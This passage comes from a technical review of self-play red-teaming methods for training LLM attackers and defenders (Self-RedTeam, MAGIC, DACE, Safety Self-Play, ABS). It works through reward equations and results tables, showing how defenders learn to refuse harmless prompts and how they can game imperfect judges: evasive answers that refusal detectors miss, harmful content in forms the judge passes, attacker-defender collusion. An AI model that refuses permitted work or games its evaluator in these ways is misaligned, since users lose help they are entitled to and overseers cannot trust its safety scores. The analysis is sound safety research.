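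This equilibrium is more useful than the one in Theorem 1, but it depends on more of the judge's labels, so mistakes in the prompt label become part of the equilibrium. The calculation also leaves out the format and revision terms, and it assumes that the two players can change separately, which they can't fully do in Self-RedTeam because they share parameters.

MAGIC has a similar reward, but its refusal term, as printed, uses the class of the seed, while Self-RedTeam uses the judge's label for the rewritten prompt. Disguising a prompt therefore can't change which response MAGIC rewards. But the difference also affects over-refusal. If the attacker turns a harmful seed into a harmless prompt and the defender answers it helpfully, MAGIC penalises the defender for not refusing, because the seed was harmful. With both reward sizes set to 1, the defender earns 0 instead of 2, even if the judge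 labels everything correctly.

The attacker gains from this intent drift, and MAGIC's reward has no faithfulness term to discourage it. The attacker is instructed to stay on topic, but if it drifts anyway, the defender learns to refuse harmless prompts.

### Over-refusal in trained defenders

In practice, safety training can produce a defender that refuses nearly everything. Liu and colleagues tested LLM-LAT, a safety training method without self-play, on Llama 3.1 8B. It removed almost all harmful responses, but the model went from answering 92.4% of harmless XSTest prompts to answering 0.4%. These prompts sound unsafe but are fine to answer, such as questions about how to "kill" a computer process.

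In self-play, the risk that the defender learns to refuse everything is greatest when all the training requests are harmful. *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* warns that if EvoSafety's defence model trains only on harmful requests, with the judge's safety verdict as its reward, it may learn to put the same generic refusal instruction in front of every prompt. This is close to the always-refusing equilibrium, because refusing never lowers the reward during training.

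Wen and colleagues report results for a comparable case. The table compares several ways of training Qwen2.5 7B. The last column is the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a judge model judges the tested model's answers to everyday instructions against those of a reference model.

| Training | Harmful responses to disguised harmful prompts | Answers to harmless prompts written like attacks | Answers to harmless XSTest prompts | AlpacaEval win rate |
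|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 99.2% | 94.0% | 33.7% |
| Plain harmful prompts only, no attacker | 12.7% | 49.6% | 99.6% | 34.5% |
| Frozen attacker | 12.7% | 91.6% | 81.2% | 23.5% |
| Attacker without prior training in attacks | 8.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% | 28.2% |
| Full MAGIC | 19.8% | 96.8% | 94.5% | 33.2% |

The defender trained only on harmful prompts refused about half of the harmless prompts written like attacks but answered almost everything else. This is odd, because it never trained on a disguised prompt. Its rate of harmful responses was about the same as that of the defender trained against a frozen attacker, but the two behaved very differently on harmless prompts. Of the trained versions, full MAGIC was the most helpful overall but also had the highest rate of harmful responses.

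The results were less balanced for the 14-billion-parameter model. MAGIC cut the model's rate of harmful responses to disguised prompts from 58.3% to 7.6%. But the share of attack-like harmless prompts it answered fell from 100% to 94.4%, and its AlpacaEval win rate from 38.1% to 31.0%.

The ordinary Llama 3.1 8B, like the modified version, over-refused when Liu and colleagues trained it without private reasoning. It answered only 52.8% of harmless prompts written to look harmful, down from 98.4% before training. When trained with the full Self-RedTeam method, which adds both private reasoning and supervised examples of good answers, it answered 93.6%. Because the method adds both, this comparison alone can't show how much of the improvement came from the reasoning. Qwen2.5 14B, trained without supervised examples in either case, answered 94.8% without private reasoning and 95.5% with it.

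All of these runs except the one on harmful prompts alone included benign seeds, so benign seeds reduce over-refusal but don't prevent it. *Reflections and Fragments* also supports this. It trained separate add-on weights for the attacker and defender, using 815 malicious and 900 benign seeds. On WildJailbreak, the trained defender for Qwen3.6 lowered the ASR from 15.4% to 7.3%, while refusals of benign prompts rose from 1.4% to 6.7%.

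For Gemma 4, an open model from Google, the ASR fell by 5.9 percentage points and refusals of benign prompts rose by 10.5, though that rise varied a lot between the three saved versions the team tested. On benign prompts from the team's own dataset, which the defender had not trained on, Qwen3.6's refusals rose by only 0.3 points. Training on benign seeds may therefore teach a defender to answer similar prompts without teaching it to distinguish benign prompts from harmful ones in general.

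### Compliant but less helpful

A defender can also become less helpful without refusing more. Liu and colleagues report this for several versions of Qwen2.5 14B.

| Training | Harmful responses to disguised harmful prompts | Answers to harmless prompts written like attacks | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 99.2% | 36.91% |
| Defender only, fixed attacks | 51.4% | 98.3% | 22.51% |
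| Self-play without private reasoning | 30.8% | 94.8% | 37.73% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 95.5% | 20.99% |
| Defender only, with supervised examples | 50.5% | 98.8% | 35.50% |
| Self-play, with supervised examples | 37.2% | 96.9% | 38.09% |

After self-play without supervised examples, the model's AlpacaEval win rate fell from 36.91% to 20.99%, but the model still answered 95.5% of the harmless prompts. Response quality can fall without lowering the reward, because any harmless response to a benign prompt earns the maximum, however poor it is, unless it counts as a refusal.

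Self-play probably didn't cause the drop, since training only the defender produced nearly the same drop and self-play without private reasoning produced none. Wen and colleagues also found that requiring their defender to reason in a fixed format made it less capable, so they removed the requirement. The most likely explanation is that the models learned to reason in the required format while the reward did nothing to maintain the quality of their answers.

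Liu and colleagues addressed this by mixing 30,000 supervised examples into training. The starting model wrote the responses in these examples, so they mostly teach the defender to keep answering as it did before. Adding them restored the win rate to 38.09% but lost some of the safety gained in self-play, as the rate of harmful responses to disguised prompts rose from 27.2% to 37.2%.

### Rewarding correct answers

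EvoSafety instead gives its defence model a reward for correct answers on benign tasks. The tasks come from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. A wrong answer earns 0. A correct answer of length L earns

0.8 + 0.2(1 − L/L_max),

where L_max is the longest response allowed. On harmful requests, the reward reverses the attacker's scale, so a response that Qwen3Guard rates safe earns 1. A generic refusal instruction can earn 1 on every harmful request, but it earns 0 on every mathematics problem that it causes the target model to refuse.

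The team chose problems that another model consistently solved, so that a wrong answer would probably be caused by the safety instruction. But GRPO learns by comparing rewards within a group, so if all 16 responses to a problem are correct and earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from them. To separate them, the length term rewards short correct answers slightly more than long ones.

This reward doesn't rely on a refusal detector, because an evasive reply to a mathematics problem is wrong. But it protects helpfulness only on tasks like those in training, so a defence model could earn nearly the full reward by letting mathematics problems through and blocking everything else. EvoSafety's target models lost little accuracy on reasoning benchmarks (at most 0.61%), but those benchmarks were GSM8K itself and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Neither is designed to test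 how a model handles harmless requests that look dangerous.

### What a faulty refusal detector still allows

Open-ended requests usually have no answer key, so designers depend on the refusal detector. If the detector misses evasive replies, a useless defender can again be part of an equilibrium, even with benign seeds and a refusal reward. Such a defender would refuse harmful prompts openly and answer harmless ones evasively. It would earn the maximum reward on every prompt, just like the ideal defender, and the attacker could not gain by changing its prompts.

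The detector doesn't have to miss every evasion for this to pay. Take prompts that the judge labels benign, with both reward sizes set to 1. Let c be the probability that the detector catches an evasion, e the probability that it mistakes a helpful answer for a refusal, and f the probability that the judge labels a helpful answer harmful. If the judge never labels evasions harmful, the average payoffs are

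2 − 2c for evading, and 2 − 2e − 2f for answering.

Evading earns more whenever c is smaller than e + f. Eiras and colleagues measured an f of 12% for WildGuard on ordinary responses. With that f and an e of 3%, evading earns more when the detector catches fewer than 15% of evasions. A detector that bad on average would be easy to notice, but the defender only needs to find one evasive style that the detector rarely catches. The threshold is higher on sensitive subjects, where judges raise more false alarms about helpful answers.

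The usual measures of over-refusal can miss this behaviour. In MAGIC, Qwen3Guard supplies the training rewards and also judges most of the evaluations, so an evasion it fails to recognise could earn reward in training and then count as compliance in the results. AlpacaEval is a partial check, because its judge compares the quality of the answers. MAGIC left the 7-billion-parameter model's win rate almost unchanged, which makes widespread evasion of everyday requests unlikely. The 14-billion-parameter model's win rate fell from 38.1% to 31.0%, which could reflect evasive answers, a general loss of quality, or both. People would have to read a sample of the answers to find out.

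## Whether attacker and defender can drift together

In a strictly zero-sum game, any mistake by the judge that helps one player hurts the other equally, so the players have no reason to cooperate against the judge. Self-play can still leave both of them behaving in ways the designers didn't want, but for other reasons.

In separate exploitation, each player learns to use the judge's mistakes to raise its own reward and lower the other's. Exploitation is joint when the same mistake raises both players' rewards, which gives both an incentive to keep exploiting it. Narrowing means the two settle into a small range of attacks and replies, which can happen even if the judge is never wrong. Only joint exploitation would be collusion, and it is the hardest of the three to produce with a zero-sum reward.

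### Separate exploitation

A zero-sum reward sets the players against each other, but neither payoff measures real safety. Self-RedTeam's formulas show how both players can drift into useless behavior without either helping the other. Suppose every reward size is 1, the attacker turns harmful seeds into harmless prompts that the judge labels harmful, and the defender has learned to refuse them. The defender then earns +2 and the attacker −1 in total. They would earn the same from a real attack that the defender refused.

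After that, the reward favors real attacks only if some of them succeed. If they succeed with probability s, they earn an average of 4s − 1, which is 4s more than the flagged harmless prompts earn. When s is 2%, that advantage is only 0.08 points, while a single round can change the attacker's payoff by 4. The attacker may then keep writing alarming but harmless prompts, and the defender may keep refusing them, because the reward for this is almost the same as for real practice.

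Judge errors that favour the defender can instead appear less often in training without being corrected. Suppose the defender complies with some harmful requests in a form that the judge scores as a safe refusal. The attacker gets its lowest game payoff on those requests, so it moves to others. Fewer of these exchanges then occur in training, but the defender may still comply in this way when it gets such requests, because nothing has penalised it for doing so.

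### What joint exploitation would take

Adding Self-RedTeam's two rewards together cancels the game payoff and leaves

R_attacker + R_defender = both format terms + revision term.

A program checks the format, so a judge's mistake can raise this total only through the revision-faithfulness term. In the earlier example, the attacker rewrites a harmful seed into a harmless prompt. If the judge labels the prompt correctly and the defender answers, the defender earns +2 and the attacker −3. If the judge wrongly labels it harmful and the defender refuses, the defender still earns +2, but the attacker earns −1. The mistake therefore raises the attacker's reward by 2 and leaves the defender's unchanged. This is close to joint exploitation, but the defender's reward gives it no incentive to seek out such mistakes.

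Both players can strictly gain if the attacker gets a large enough bonus from outside the contest. In an invented example with the same game payoffs, real attacks succeed 30% of the time, so the defender's average payoff from them is 0.8. The designers also give the attacker a bonus of 1.5 for any prompt in a style that looks new. The attacker has found a new-looking style of harmless prompt that the judge always flags and the defender always refuses.

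| Attacker's prompt | Defender's reward | Attacker's game payoff | Bonus | Attacker's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real attack in a familiar style | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Harmless prompt in a new style | 2 | −2 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

The attacker gives up 1.2 points in the contest to collect a bonus of 1.5 outside it, and the defender wins every round. Both rewards go up, and the defender gets no practice against real attacks. Any bonus above 1.2 would have this effect.

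In *DACE*, Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026) add a bonus of this kind to stop the attacker from repeating itself. They acknowledge that it makes the game general-sum, so the two rewards no longer have a fixed total. Their attacker must declare a strategy with every prompt, choosing one of 12 categories of harm and one of 10 styles, for 120 possible combinations. An archive of successful attacks records how often each combination occurs. The bonus measures how much the new prompt would even out these frequencies, as a share of the largest improvement any single prompt could make. It runs from 0 to 1 and is halved if the attack fails.

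A failed attack can thus earn a bonus of at most 0.5. If the game rewards have size 1, this is too little to make the trade in the invented example worthwhile. But the attacker could exploit the bonus more simply by declaring a rare strategy and then writing its usual prompt. Yu and colleagues have the program read the strategy from the attacker's own declaration to avoid relying on another language model as a judge, and the format reward checks only that the declaration is valid. To keep the declarations accurate, they rely on supervised examples before reinforcement learning, the format reward, and an audit afterwards, which can reveal false declarations only after they have been rewarded.

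Rewards for partial progress can also change the game. *Reflections and Fragments* gives a minimal example with a single round, in which the defender's payoff is 0 whether it refuses or answers. Adding 1 point for answering makes always answering the only equilibrium strategy. The paper also proves that one kind of progress reward doesn't change the equilibria. The designers keep a running score for the conversation, fix its starting and final values, and reward each player with its share of the change after every turn. If the score goes from 0 to 0.4 to 0.7 and back to 0, the extra rewards are +0.4, +0.3 and −0.7. They cancel, so every strategy earns what it did before. The reward used in the paper's experiments draws on this idea but doesn't meet the conditions of the proof.

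That reward also lets the judge return a separate verdict when the attacker's attempt has lost its harmful content, so the attacker's failure doesn't automatically count as the defender's success. In the invented example, the defender would no longer gain from the harmless prompts, provided the judge labelled them harmless.

### Two rising reward curves

Safety Self-Play, the one-model system in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, produced the result that looks most like joint exploitation. The system converts its judge's score from 1 to 5 into an attack reward between 0 and 1, and the defence reward is 1 minus the attack reward. The team writes that this coupling prevents solutions that improve both objectives at once. Yet an appendix shows both reward curves trending upwards, which the team presents as a sign that both roles are getting better.

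In each round the two rewards add up to 1, so their averages over the same rounds also add up to 1. Both curves can rise only if they cover different rounds. Safety Self-Play makes this possible by replaying failures. The attacker retries requests on which it failed, and the defender retries prompts on which it failed. Suppose half of each curve comes from new rounds, where both players average 0.5, and half from replays, where each player's reward climbs from 0.2 to 0.6. Both curves then rise from 0.35 to 0.55, even though the two rewards still add up to 1 in every round. Without replay, the team's curves were almost perfect mirror images that fluctuated around 0.5, as the formula requires.

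The replayed part can rise because the players have learned something, or by chance, since a prompt enters the pool after a single bad response and the next response to it will often be better. Either can happen without the players exploiting the judge together.

The main results published for Self-RedTeam, MAGIC, DACE, Safety Self-Play and the separate-adapter method described below don't include a direct test for joint exploitation, so whether it happens is an open question. To show it, a team would have to find exchanges that people label differently from the judge, check that the judge's wrong labels gave both players more reward than the right ones would have, and show that such exchanges became more common during training.

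### One model in both roles

When a single model plays both roles, the players might drift together even if the rewards are exactly opposed, because every update to one role also changes the other. La Malfa and colleagues make this argument in *The Attacker in the Mirror*. They write the combined update for a prompt x, a response y and a defender's reward r as the average of

r × [∇log π(y | x) − ∇log π(x)].

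Moving the parameters in the direction of each ∇log π makes that text more likely. If the defender resists an attack and r is positive, the update makes the safe response more likely and the attack prompt less likely. If the attack succeeds and r is negative, the update makes the prompt more likely and the harmful response less likely. La Malfa and colleagues argue that these changes conflict because they act on the same parameters. The model then settles into a state they call self-consistency, in which it agrees with itself and the attacker no longer seriously challenges the defender.

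The formula doesn't follow from their definitions. They define the attacker's objective J_A as exactly −J_D, where J_D is the defender's objective, and make both depend on the same parameters. The two full gradients then sum to zero, so the model would never change. Their formula is correct only if each role's reward is applied only to the tokens that role wrote. Self-play programs normally work this way, so the argument still holds for them.

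The same detail matters for Safety Self-Play, whose printed objective adds the defence reward to λ times the attack reward. Since the attack reward is 1 minus the defence reward, the sum is

λ + (1 − λ) × defence reward.

The attacker and defender compete only because the program uses each role's reward to update just that role's tokens. If both rewards updated all the tokens, then with λ below 1 the attacker would learn to lose on purpose, and the model would be colluding with itself. At λ = 1, the model would learn nothing.

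With this correction, one can work out what sharing parameters does. The calculation isn't in the paper, and it holds only for small steps of plain gradient ascent. Let g_D be the update from the defender's tokens, g_A the update from the attacker's tokens, and η the step size. After one shared step in the direction g_D + g_A,

- the defender's reward against the old attacker rises by η(‖g_D‖² + g_A·g_D),
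- the attacker's reward against the old defender rises by η(‖g_A‖² + g_A·g_D), and
- the defender's reward against the new attacker changes by η(‖g_D‖² − ‖g_A‖²).

The dot product g_A·g_D is negative if the two updates conflict and positive if they help each other. If the updates are equally large and the cosine of the angle between them is −0.5, each role makes half the progress it would with its own parameters. At +0.5, each makes 1.5 times as much. If the cosine is close to zero, sharing parameters makes almost no difference.

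The product cancels in the last line, and the training rewards reflect only that line. To this approximation, the reward curve is therefore the same whether the two players hold each other back or improve at full speed. Researchers can detect the problem only by measuring the updates directly or by testing each role against opponents from outside the run.

The theory gives no strong reason to expect the updates to conflict much, but how much they do is an empirical question. La Malfa and colleagues leave the role instructions out of their notation for simplicity, but these instructions allow one set of parameters to produce two different behaviours, much as a single model can translate in both directions between two languages. Some behaviour does leak between the roles. In Self-RedTeam, for example, Llama's tendency to refuse carried over to the attacker.

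### Giving each role its own adapter

La Malfa and colleagues propose a remedy called Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play (ABS), which freezes the original model and trains two adapters (small sets of extra parameters), one for the attacker and one for the defender. For the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, the larger adapters add about 250 million parameters, and a full run takes five hours on three high-end graphics processors. The seeds, the judge (WildGuard) and the training method are otherwise close to those of Self-RedTeam.

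The team tested attackers on 100 harmful requests, with GPT-5.4 as the judge instead of WildGuard. The table gives attack success rates.

| Attacker and target | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| ABS attacker, untrained model | 35% | 24% |
| Self-RedTeam attacker, untrained model | 18% | 9% |
| ABS attacker, Self-RedTeam defender | 17% | 18% |
| Self-RedTeam attacker, ABS defender | 6% | 6% |

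La Malfa and colleagues summarise this as about 10% higher attack success when the two methods play each other and 15% higher against the untrained model. Both figures are percentage points. Each gap is at least about two and a half times its standard error, so chance in the choice of requests probably doesn't explain the gaps, but a different training run might give other results.

The comparison with the untrained model is cleaner because both attackers face the same target. When the methods play each other, a stronger ABS attacker and a weaker Self-RedTeam defender would both widen the gap. La Malfa and colleagues conclude that the shared-model defender is much more permissive, but most of the gap seems to come from the attackers. At 3 billion parameters, the Self-RedTeam defender cut the ABS attacker's success by about half, from 35% to 17%, while the ABS defender cut the Self-RedTeam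 attacker's by two thirds, from 18% to 6%. At 7 billion, the Self-RedTeam defender cut its opponent's success by a quarter and the ABS defender by a third.

It is less clear that sharing parameters caused the difference. The methods also differ in what they train, since Self-RedTeam updates the whole model and ABS updates only small adapters. A single adapter serving both roles would have been the natural control. The attacks also differed greatly in length, averaging 233 tokens for the 3-billion-parameter ABS attacker and 59 for Self-RedTeam. The team thinks that length and varied wording were key to the ABS attacks' success. Measured by similarity in meaning, neither method's attacks were consistently more diverse.

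Which method's defender did better on standard safety tests depended on the model's size. With 3 billion parameters, ABS did better than Self-RedTeam on all seven measures of refusing harmful requests. With 7 billion, each method did better on three and they tied on one. With 14 billion, Self-RedTeam did better on five. Small models may have trouble holding two roles in one set of parameters, as the self-consistency argument suggests. But updating all of a small model's parameters can also weaken its general abilities. Self-RedTeam lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's average score on reasoning tests from 74.5% to 67.1%, while ABS lowered it only to 73.8%.

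La Malfa and colleagues also blame colliding updates for Self-RedTeam's extra refusals of harmless requests, but their evidence for the 7-billion-parameter model is inconsistent. In one table, the ABS defender answered 88.4% of harmless XSTest prompts, slightly fewer than Self-RedTeam's 88.8%. Another table lists 91.5% for what appears to be the same measurement.

Safety Self-Play's own comparison, however, favors a single shared model. When *Be Your Own Red Teamer* replaced that model with two separate ones, the average success rate of six attacks on Qwen2.5 7B rose from 2.0% to 6.2%. The separate models did worse in all 24 combinations of attack and starting model. A shared defender might benefit from learning how attacks work, which would correspond to a positive product in the calculation above. But the evaluation used the same kind of judge and scoring scale as the training, so part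 of the shared model's advantage could be skill at satisfying that judge.

Self-RedTeam's attacks were also more diverse under joint training than with a frozen defender, so a model that plays both roles doesn't necessarily become repetitive. But that comparison varied whether the defender kept learning, and it didn't test whether separate parameters would have produced even more variety.

The attacker and defender still depend on each other when they have separate adapters. *Reflections and Fragments* proves that separate adapters remove interference between parameters, since the two updates change different parameters. But the defender still learns from the prompts the attacker writes, so if the attacker moves towards prompts that the judge mislabels, the defender trains on those labels. The proof doesn't cover whether training converges or whether the result is safe.

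In that study's experiments, both roles improved with separate adapters. On 100 held-out requests, the trained attacker for Qwen3.6 raised the success rate against the untrained defender from 17% to 29%, and the trained defender lowered the untrained attacker's rate from 17% to 7.7%. These are gains over untrained roles, so they don't show how a shared model would have done. The judge was another copy of the frozen model that the players started from, so it might share blind spots with them that an unrelated judge would not have.

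### Attackers that stop finding anything new

There is better evidence for narrowing, which Yu and colleagues measured in Wen and colleagues' MAGIC. The two teams overlap, so some of the researchers were examining their own earlier work.

Each attacker rewrote 600 plain harmful requests, and GPT-4o judged the target models' responses. Four of the targets, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B, were not used in the training runs.

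| Attacker | Average success on four outside models | Success on MAGIC's defender | Success on DACE's defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 33.5% | 10.5% | 10.3% |
| MAGIC, step 150 | 43.9% | 7.7% | 4.0% |
| MAGIC, step 300 | 14.3% | 3.8% | 3.7% |
| DACE, step 150 | 63.5% | 15.0% | 4.5% |
| DACE, step 300 | 67.7% | 16.3% | 5.3% |

Between steps 150 and 300, MAGIC's attacker went from better than an untrained attacker to much worse. DACE's attacker kept improving against outside models, while its success rate against its own defender stayed around 5% throughout. A low success rate inside the run is therefore not enough to determine whether the attacker is weak or is strong but facing a strong defender.

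Yu and colleagues call the failure attack strategy collapse. They define it as a fall in the entropy of the attacker's strategies, a measure of how evenly its attacks are spread, below some fraction of the maximum. Over the last 15 training steps, MAGIC's attacks covered 55 of the 120 combinations of harm and style, while DACE's covered 106. But their entropies were surprisingly close, at 3.38 and 3.46 out of a possible 4.79. Attackers that used 29 and 32 strategies equally often would have the same entropies. So DACE's attacker tried many more strategies but used most of them rarely. The labels may not be strictly comparable, since the team had to label MAGIC's attacks afterwards, while DACE's attacker labels its own.

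A collapse to the equivalent of 29 strategies seems too small to explain a fall from 43.9% to 14.3%. Overfitting to a single opponent doesn't explain it well either, because MAGIC's attacker also got worse against its own defender. Intent drift would fit the numbers better, because prompts that no longer ask for anything harmful would fail against every model. MAGIC's reward favours this drift once the defender refuses nearly every harmful prompt. Nobody has tested this explanation, but reading a sample of the prompts from step 300 would be one way to do so.

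Whatever the cause, a defender learns little from such an attacker. DACE's defenders were safer than MAGIC's in most tests. On Qwen2.5 7B, for example, AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate fell from 54.7% with MAGIC to 42.8% with DACE, as judged by GPT-4o. A multi-turn attack outside DACE's list of strategies still succeeded on 79.1% of requests, down from 85.4%. DACE adds both the strategy bonus and a replay of old attacks to the training, so these comparisons don't separate the effect of more varied attacks from that of replay. GPT-Red guards against narrowing differently, by making one attacker face many defenders.

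When the attacker narrows to a few kinds of prompt, the judge's mistakes on other kinds don't influence training, so the team won't discover them there. But a mistake on one of the kinds the attacker still uses affects a large share of the updates.

### Whether replay repeats the judge's mistakes

A defender that trains only on the latest attacks can forget how to handle earlier ones. Replay is meant to prevent this. Safety Self-Play stores a jailbreak prompt when the defender's reward for it is below 0.5, and a request when the attacker's reward for it is below 0.5. It later retries the stored items, scores them with the same judge, and removes an item once its reward reaches 0.5.

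The judge's two kinds of mistake have very different effects here. If the judge misses a harmful response, the defender gets a high reward and the prompt never enters the defender's pool. The attacker gets a low reward for an attack that worked, so the request goes into the attacker's pool and the attacker learns to try something else. If the judge wrongly flags a harmless response, the prompt enters the defender's pool as a failure and stays there for as long as the judge keeps flagging the responses.

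False alarms can therefore come to dominate the pool even if few of them enter. Suppose the pool starts with 90 real failures and 10 false alarms, and each replay removes 30% of the remaining real failures but only 5% of the remaining false alarms, because the judge tends to repeat its mistakes. After ten replays, about 2.5 real failures and 6 false alarms are left, so the share of false alarms has grown from 10% to about 70%.

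*Be Your Own Red Teamer* reports that the pools levelled off at about 80 items each and that most early failures left the defender's pool over time. A few "hard" early cases remained at the end. They may be real weaknesses or prompts that the judge always gets wrong, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which. The easiest way for a defender to clear a persistent false alarm is to refuse outright. Safety Self-Play's training includes no benign requests to discourage this, so it comes close to the conditions for the always-refuse equilibrium. The trained Qwen2.5 7B refused 25.3% of the safe prompts in a test of over-refusal. The other defences in the comparison led to more refusals, but the paper gives no figure for the untrained model.

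The rule for choosing which items to replay limits the damage somewhat. An item's priority is

(1 − r) + √2 × √(ln N / (n + 1)),

where r is its latest reward, n is the number of times it has been replayed, and N is the number of items in the pool. Rewards come in steps of 0.25, so every item in the pool has a reward of 0 or 0.25, and the first part of the formula differs by at most 0.25 between items. With 80 items, the second part is about 2.96 for a new item and 0.94 for one with nine replays. New items therefore come first, and a stubborn false alarm can't crowd them out. It just never leaves.

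Yu and colleagues criticise this rule because a single lucky refusal can remove an attack that is still dangerous. DACE instead counts each stored attack's successes and failures and uses them to estimate the probability that it will succeed. It shrinks both counts by 10% every round so that older results matter less. To choose attacks for replay, it draws a random value from each attack's range of plausible probabilities and picks those with the highest values.

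This handles randomness in the defender's responses better, but it probably makes systematic judge errors worse. If DACE replays a prompt every round and the judge wrongly flags every response to it, the success count approaches 10 and the estimated threat approaches 92%. A real attack that now works half the time would be estimated at about 50%. DACE would therefore usually prioritize the false alarm, and would treat it as one of the best-established threats in the pool. DACE also counts responses as harmful when Qwen3Guard grades them "controversial", which probably lets in more false alarms.

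Replay could make such errors easier to find, though, because persistent mistakes should collect among the items that have stayed in the pool longest, which are few enough for people to read. In Safety Self-Play, checking the defender's whole pool would mean reading about 80 prompts and their latest responses.

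## Telling real safety gains from gains on the judge

Defenders trained by self-play usually have a lower reported ASR afterwards, but the rate can fall without any gain in safety. If a is again the true ASR, m the judge's miss rate and f its false-alarm rate, the reported ASR is

q = (1 − m)a + f(1 − a).

Training makes the defender safer only if it lowers a, the true rate of harmful responses. But q, the rate at which the judge flags responses, can also fall for two other reasons. The judge's miss rate, m, rises if the defender learns to give harmful content in forms that the judge passes. The judge's false-positive rate, f, falls if a defender that used to answer attacks with vague, alarming but harmless text learns to refuse in plain words, which judges rarely flag. The second change is harmless, but it can look like a large gain in safety.

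A judge whose error rates stay constant can't create a false gain. Suppose that throughout training the judge misses no successful attacks (m = 0) and wrongly counts 5% of failed attacks as successful (f = 5%). If the measured attack success rate q falls from 21.8% to 10.8%, the true rate a has fallen from 17.7% to 6.1%, which is a larger relative drop than the reported one. A team can therefore use an imperfect judge to show that its defender got safer, as long as it has evidence that the judge's errors didn't shift in the defender's favour during training.

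Liu and colleagues try to show, with three arguments, that Self-RedTeam's gains are not an artefact of the training judge. This is the fullest such attempt among the self-play systems described so far.

### Training with a different judge

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B twice, once with WildGuard as the judge and once with Qwen3Guard, and report scoring both defenders with WildGuard. The Qwen3Guard-trained defender did better on 8 of 11 measures, five of which are shown in the table. If the WildGuard-trained defender had mainly learned to exploit WildGuard, it should have had the better scores.

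| Measure | Before training | Trained with WildGuard | Trained with Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses, disguised WildJailbreak prompts | 86.4% | 48.9% | 44.1% |
| Harmful responses, disguised WildGuard test prompts | 30.3% | 17.9% | 15.6% |
| Harmful responses, disguised HarmBench prompts | 27.8% | 16.1% | 14.2% |
| Answers to harmless prompts written like attacks | 99.2% | 97.9% | 97.6% |
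| Answers to harmless XSTest prompts | 94.8% | 96.0% | 94.9% |

The Qwen3Guard-trained defender never earned a reward from WildGuard, yet its WildGuard scores improved at least as much as those of the WildGuard-trained defender. This is decent evidence against the simplest kind of reward hacking, because mistakes that only WildGuard makes can't explain most of the improvement.

Mistakes that both judges make could still explain part of the gain, since guard models may share many of their errors on responses to attacks. A defender would pass this test if it learned a style that both judges wrongly rate as safe.

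The comparison could also miss some fitting to WildGuard alone. Liu and colleagues describe Qwen3Guard as the more capable judge, so training with it may have produced a better defender, which could hide whatever the other defender gained from exploiting WildGuard. Scoring both defenders with both judges would help separate the two effects. The reported ASRs in this example are invented.

| Defender | Scored by WildGuard | Scored by Qwen3Guard |
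|---|---|---|
| Trained with WildGuard | 20% | 30% |
| Trained with Qwen3Guard | 18% | 16% |

The Qwen3Guard-trained defender has the lower ASR in both columns, but its lead grows from 2 points to 14 when Qwen3Guard is the judge. That would suggest at least one defender was overfitted to the judge it trained with. The published comparison corresponds to the first column, which looks reassuring on its own.

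On the three measures that didn't improve, the defender tied on plain HarmBench requests and did slightly worse on both tests of harmless prompts (by about three of XSTest's 250). Those small declines matter because most of the 11 measures count harmful responses, so they mainly test whether the defender exploited the judge's failures to flag harm. A defender that had learned to refuse whatever the judge wrongly flags would still score very well on those measures.

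### Other judges and live attacks

The second line of evidence comes from attacks that search for weaknesses in the trained defender and are scored by judges that were not used in training. In PAIR, another language model repeatedly rewrites a prompt after reading the target's replies. AutoDAN produces readable prompts by selecting, combining and mutating the more successful ones. X-Teaming spreads a harmful request over several turns of conversation. The HarmBench classifier judged PAIR and AutoDAN, and GPT-4o judged X-Teaming. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) before and after Self-RedTeam training.

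| Model | PAIR | AutoDAN | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 29.7% → 14.8% | 51.8% → 45.2% | 88% → 62% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 30.5% → 18.5% | 55.5% → 33.6% | 88% → 80% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 21.8% → 10.8% | 17.0% → 10.5% | 76% → 66% |

All nine rates fell, by an average of 31.3% of their starting values. This is the most convincing of the three arguments because the judges and the attacks both came from outside the training run. By contrast, Self-RedTeam's HarmBench test of disguised prompts uses stored attacks that other researchers wrote against 22 older models.

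If the PAIR result for the 14-billion-parameter model reflected no real safety gain, the HarmBench classifier would have to be missing about 56% of harmful responses, up from the 12% that Eiras and colleagues measured on ordinary responses. This estimate ignores false alarms. In their tests, rewriting responses as stories didn't raise the miss rate that far, but adding long passages of harmless text did. Such a rise is possible in principle, but it would take a marked change in how the defender writes.

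False alarms are harder to rule out. *A Coin Flip for Safety*, which found judges close to chance on flagged responses, included both PAIR and the HarmBench classifier. Suppose only 5 points of the original 21.8% were real successes and the other 16.8 were false alarms. A defender that learned to refuse more plainly could then lower the reported rate to 10.8% while the real success rate stayed at 5%. Labelling the flagged responses from before and after training would settle this, and at these rates there would be few to label.

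The X-Teaming results come from only 50 requests. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the drop from 88% to 80% means the attack succeeded on 40 requests instead of 44. Even if those four were the only requests whose outcome changed, chance alone would move all four in the same direction one time in eight. The 3-billion-parameter model's drop, from 44 requests to 31, is much less likely to be chance.

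The measure may also understate progress. Each request gets ten attack plans. If one success is enough to count the request as broken and the plans are independent, an 88% rate corresponds to about 19% success per plan, and an 80% rate to about 15%. However, GPT-4o both planned and judged these attacks, so it may score a conversation that follows the plan as a success when a person would disagree.

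None of the three attacks was designed to find harmful responses that WildGuard wrongly passes. PAIR and AutoDAN adapt to the defender, but neither specifically targets prompts on which it has learned to comply in a form that WildGuard accepts. If such prompts are rare, the attacks will mostly miss them. Even if they are common, the attacks will expose the problem only when the HarmBench classifier or GPT-4o labels the defender's answers harmful. Lower ASRs under new judges therefore make WildGuard-specific hacking less likely, but they don't show how a defender would fare against an attacker that targeted the mistakes rewarded in the defender's training.

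### Benchmarks with predefined labels

The remaining argument is that four benchmarks score the defender against their own predefined labels instead of labels from a guard model. These are XSTest, DAN (a collection of prompts that ask for an unrestricted persona), OR-Bench and the StrongREJECT benchmark (a set of harmful requests released with the judge of the same name).

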